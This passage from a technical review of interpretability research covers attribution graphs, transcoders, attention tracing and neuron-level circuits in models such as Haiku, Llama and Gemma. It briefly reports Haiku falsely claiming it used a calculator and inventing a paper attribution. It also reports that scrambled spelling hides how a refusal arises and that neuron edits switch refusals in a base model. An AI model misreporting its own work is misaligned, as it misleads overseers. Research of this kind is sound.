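$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}f_i\,f_j\,\bigl(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\bigr)+\text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

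Latent $i$ is active at the current token and latent $j$ at the earlier one, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights for the comparison.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", only in the calculation of where heads attend, Haiku predicted other common names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10 percent of all heads, partly because other heads compensated. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option where a "correct answer" latent is active. Moving this latent from option B to another option changed Haiku's choice.

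The method also revealed a mechanism that latents alone could not have shown. Haiku answers "yes" if asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" if asked whether it is red. In both cases, later latents receive similar inputs from the word "banana", but one set of attention heads attends to the word and carries those inputs when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" latent for a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

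In this extension, a transcoder edge can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it crosses. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, but this makes edges that pass through an MLP nonlinear. The formula also explains a head's score for one token at a time, although tokens compete for attention. The researchers still couldn't trace how Haiku computes the "correct answer" latent, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

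Work on attention has continued in 2026. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the comparison between queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*). Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating what individual attention heads do (*HeadVis*).

### Errors and inactive latents

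Error nodes sometimes cover almost everything of interest in a graph. Haiku refused a harmful request that Ameisen and colleagues had written in scrambled spelling. The latents for refusal appear in the graph, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request. The transcoder probably does badly here because the text is so unlike its training data. This seriously limits the graphs' use in safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

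Attribution graphs also leave out latents that cause an answer by staying off. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. Suppose the default input to such a latent is +5 and the name "Michael Jordan" adds −7. The total is −2, so the latent is off and Haiku can answer. Graphs contain only active latents, so the graph of this answer doesn't include the "can't answer" latent.

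The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", for whom the latents stay on. The mechanism also helps explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Latents for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku say that it didn't know. To find such cases, a researcher needs a suitable second prompt or a guess about which of the millions of inactive latents matters.

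These gaps also weaken any claim that a step is absent from the model. In one example, Haiku had to compute the cosine of a large number and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku could still have done one that the graph didn't capture. They also found latents for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents.

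Even when latents for a concept exist, they may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specific latents, so a graph for one of these prompts may be little help in understanding the others.

### How well graphs predict the model

The case studies test a few chosen steps. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important connections. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, however, because the edits covered the next two layers and so included many direct connections.

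In a stricter test, the researchers made the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its substitute, held the errors constant, and compared the whole effect on the activations. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best scaling, a similarity of 0.8 leaves $1-0.8^2=36$ percent of the squared change unexplained, and the reported figure was about 40 percent. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

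Larger cross-layer transcoders reconstructed activations better but were slightly less faithful on this test. Per-layer transcoders had similar results. Both models kept their attention patterns frozen, so the comparison leaves out any effect the change would have had on attention.

The successful case studies don't contradict these results, because their tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether later groups of latents and the output moved in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. A graph that passes it may identify the right concepts but be wrong about individual edges.

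### Latents that switch on and off

A change in one latent can also change which latents are active in the next layer, and a standard graph cannot predict this because its list of nodes is fixed. Li (2026) measured how often this happens in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Most of the tests used TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, not Anthropic's transcoders. In five public pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

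Suppose that an SAE keeps the two largest of three values, which are 4, 1.5 and 1.4. A small intervention changes them to 4, 1.4 and 1.5:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Predicted by the standard graph | 4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Actual result | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

The values before selection moved by only 0.1, but two activations changed by 1.5. Li defines a value's margin as the distance it must move to change the selection. The proposed "margin graph" predicts the new values of all latents, including inactive ones, and then repeats the selection, which gives the right result in this example. On a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

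The margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but Li found that it predicted the model's behavior worse. The test measured how an intervention changes the model's preference for the right verb form in subject–verb agreement. The average error was 0.146 using activations predicted by the standard graph and 0.285 using those from the margin graph, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

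The reason is the reconstruction error. In the example, the network's activation hardly changes, but its reconstruction loses $1.5d_2$ and gains $1.5d_3$. The error must therefore change by almost the opposite amount. Let $x'$, $\hat{x}'$ and $\varepsilon'$ be the activation, reconstruction and error after the intervention. The test combined the new reconstruction with the old error $\varepsilon$, which gives

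$$\hat{x}'+\varepsilon=x'+(\varepsilon-\varepsilon').$$

The better the graph predicts the switch between latents, the more of this unwanted difference enters the model. In the public TopK pairs, the latents that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation. Much of the switching therefore comes from the dictionary's selection rule rather than the network.

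This could be one reason discrepancies grow with depth in Anthropic's tests, which also held the errors constant. When Li predicted an intervention's effect two layers later through the latents in between, the prediction error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the activation itself through both layers gave an error of 0.053.

The size of the problem depends on the selection rule. In a ReLU SAE, a latent that switches on starts near zero, and switching accounted for only 5 percent of the change. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, in which a latent jumps from zero to its threshold, so they could have the same problem as TopK, but Li did not test them. A researcher who only wants to know how the latents respond to a few interventions can avoid the problem by running the model again, which was also faster in most of the timing tests.

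Latents just below the cutoff also explain part of the difference between training runs. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds and tried to rebuild one run's graph from combinations of another run's latents. This recovered 85 percent of the graph using all of the second run's latents, but only 47 percent using just its active ones. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive latents closest to the cutoff restored about three quarters of the drop.

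## Circuits traced in the network's own neurons

A circuit made of the network's own neurons has no error nodes or latents that switch on and off, because both come from the dictionary. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too numerous and too mixed in meaning to interpret. In several studies from 2026, researchers argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

### Which neurons to count

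On subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, the neuron circuits of Marks and colleagues were about a hundred times larger than their SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues trace most of this gap to where earlier studies read the neurons. An MLP first computes a long vector $h$ of activations, one for each neuron. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream:

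$$m=W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of $m$, rather than the entries of $h$, as the neurons. Changing one entry of $h$ moves $m$ along a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which changes nearly all of $m$'s coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, $m$ has 4,096 coordinates, so the effect of one neuron can look like the combined effect of thousands of units.

The MLP applies its nonlinearity to each coordinate of $h$ separately, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, so that their activations are 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get 1 and −1. We therefore have reason to expect training to align useful quantities with the coordinates of $h$, but little reason to expect this for the coordinates of $m$.

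Arora and colleagues compared the two choices on Llama 3.1 8B. They selected circuits with 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 other pairs. At similar faithfulness, circuits made from entries of $h$ were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from entries of $m$, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

### A better estimate of influence

The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, or RelP. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in their tests, and RelP takes one:

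1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their recorded values.
3. Compute the gradient of the score in this simplified model, halving it wherever two varying quantities multiply each other.
4. Multiply the gradient at each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two prompts.
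5. Keep the neurons with the largest results and test them by ablation in the original model.

The freezing and halving matter because Llama's neurons are gated. Each one computes

$$h=g\,\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the layer's input and $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $g=-1.28$, the product $g\,\sigma(g)$ is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives $g$ no credit. If we freeze $\sigma(g)$ at its value of 0.22, the slope becomes 0.22, and $g$ gets credit for the whole product.

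Halving prevents double counting. With $g=2$ and $u=3$, the neuron's activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. If the gradient were used without halving, $g$ and $u$ would each get 5.3 of credit, twice the correct total, and every gated layer on a path would double the credit that passes through it.

With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the behaviour. The SAE circuits were no smaller, even though Arora and colleagues let them include error nodes. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to SAEs, and using larger SAEs made little difference.

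A circuit with few neurons can still have far too many connections for a person to read. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. The circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

Agreement may also be a favourable task, since on other tasks Li and Subramani found neuron circuits much larger than equally specific latent circuits.

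### The Dallas question in neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these 23 into six groups that match the ones in Anthropic's graph of Haiku.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The exception was the "state" group, which didn't change the top answer. In a test on 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

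This is good evidence that small groups of neurons influence the answer, but weaker evidence for the groups' labels, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and some fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". Someone who saw only these descriptions would probably not have guessed the circuit.

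### Why transcoders won in Anthropic's comparison

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who developed attribution graphs compared transcoders with neurons. They found that transcoders were clearly more readable at a given reconstruction error and produced clearly better graphs. But they set every neuron activation below a fixed threshold to zero. A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance, because a weakly active neuron can have a large output vector. In a model with gated neurons, a simple threshold could also discard strongly negative activations.

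Arora and colleagues instead rank neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, keep the top-ranked ones, and hold the rest at their average values rather than at zero. They complain that Anthropic left out the simplest comparison, running the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of the transcoder.

The two comparisons also differ in scope, since Anthropic's graph scores cover everything that contributes to a prediction on ordinary text, while the agreement score covers only the model's preference for one verb form over another. The results don't contradict each other, because 200 neurons could determine that preference even if the rest of the prediction depends on many thousands. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders. A direct test would need to compare both kinds of unit on the same prompts, using the same score and ranking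 method.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Small circuits are of little use if nobody can read their neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons in modern models are readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the question.

Cammarata, who calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

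The result depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata counts "offshoots" as part of the same job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron mixed. Weak activations also bring in looser associations, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the threshold and warns against relying on a single score.

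Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for mixed neurons in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. A smaller version of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. These results are evidence against superposition in InceptionV1. They don't refute the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which show that superposition can happen but not how common it is in large networks.

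*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examines what neurons do in circuits. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

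They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. A judge model given a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. A harder test used the description to predict strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, putting the predicted values into the model undid 73 percent of the damage that this procedure could undo. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The study includes baselines with random directions in place of neurons, which matter because partly random dictionaries get high scores.

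In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the Gospel of John. The link is the name "John", which the neuron promotes in both cases. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only when it is active, doesn't mention the name.

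| Study | What it counts | When it counts as one job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Poles | The activating texts share a main theme, including related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | One mode accounts for nearly all of the causal effect | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron contributing to the output | The neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more |

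These three results measure different quantities. If 90 percent of poles have one role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one role at each pole, and those two roles may differ. The 99 percent is a share of cases, so a neuron could pass in every case and still contribute different concepts in different texts.

The last count also relies on the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to estimate which concepts an internal direction makes the model ready to express. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions add a lot of noise to this average and proposes a version that mostly discards them.

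### Replies to the neuron studies

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons are sparse. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that the 92.2 percent figure excludes an expert that processes every token, which the test never pruned. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this share to 12 percent.

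The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Larger models therefore have more active neurons to explain. By comparison, Haiku's largest transcoder uses only a few hundred latents per token, though it reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

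Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, which suggests that much of the selectivity comes from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The reply does not test the 90 percent estimate, but its authors plan a separate labelling study to do so.

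testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that explanations of familiar text are the least useful ones for safety. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. On text like the scrambled request that defeated Haiku's transcoder, neurons would have no reconstruction error, but their descriptions could still be wrong.

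### From readable neurons to variables

A neuron can be easy to describe without being a variable the network uses. The Dallas experiment scaled groups of neurons up or down, which tests only whether they influence the answer. An interchange test would copy the "Texas" group's activations from a question about a Californian city into the Dallas question and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".

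*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B, came closer to this test. Transferring the activation of one late neuron from a prompt about California to one about Texas raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4 percent. The neuron seems to carry only part of the variable. Most neurons in this model looked mixed. The readable ones were mainly those with a large estimated influence on the answer, and some of these made sense only when the researcher compared similar prompts. A study that describes only the neurons in its circuits could therefore make the network look easier to interpret than it is.

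Other variables clearly need a group of neurons. Llama's addition neurons produce a position on a circle only when their outputs are summed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact can still be read from them together, but no single neuron encodes it. Reading neurons one at a time can therefore miss such variables, as can reading latents one at a time.

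Neurons are also found only in the MLPs. The residual stream's coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's output unchanged. The same is true of the values that an attention head copies between tokens. RelP freezes attention patterns, so neuron graphs built with it don't explain those patterns, and neither did Anthropic's first attribution graphs.

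This gap could matter for safety. In the Gemma project, changing 100 to 200 neurons in the base model was enough to switch its first word from one that begins a refusal to one that begins an engaged reply. The same method could not overcome refusals in the chat version. Overcoming them required copying the residual stream at every layer and prompt position, and attention probably plays a central part.

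Neurons have practical uses without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had the same disadvantage, so switching from latents to neurons does not make inactivity good evidence that a concept is absent.

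### Decomposing the weights

A third choice is to split up the network's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes all the weights $W$ as a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_c P_c.$$

Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with only a few used for any one input. A component can include weights from several layers, so the method doesn't depend on neurons or any other choice of axes. In toy networks with known mechanisms, it separated features in superposition and identified a computation spread over two layers. The method needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later made it more robust with stochastic parameter decomposition, which they also tested on toy networks.
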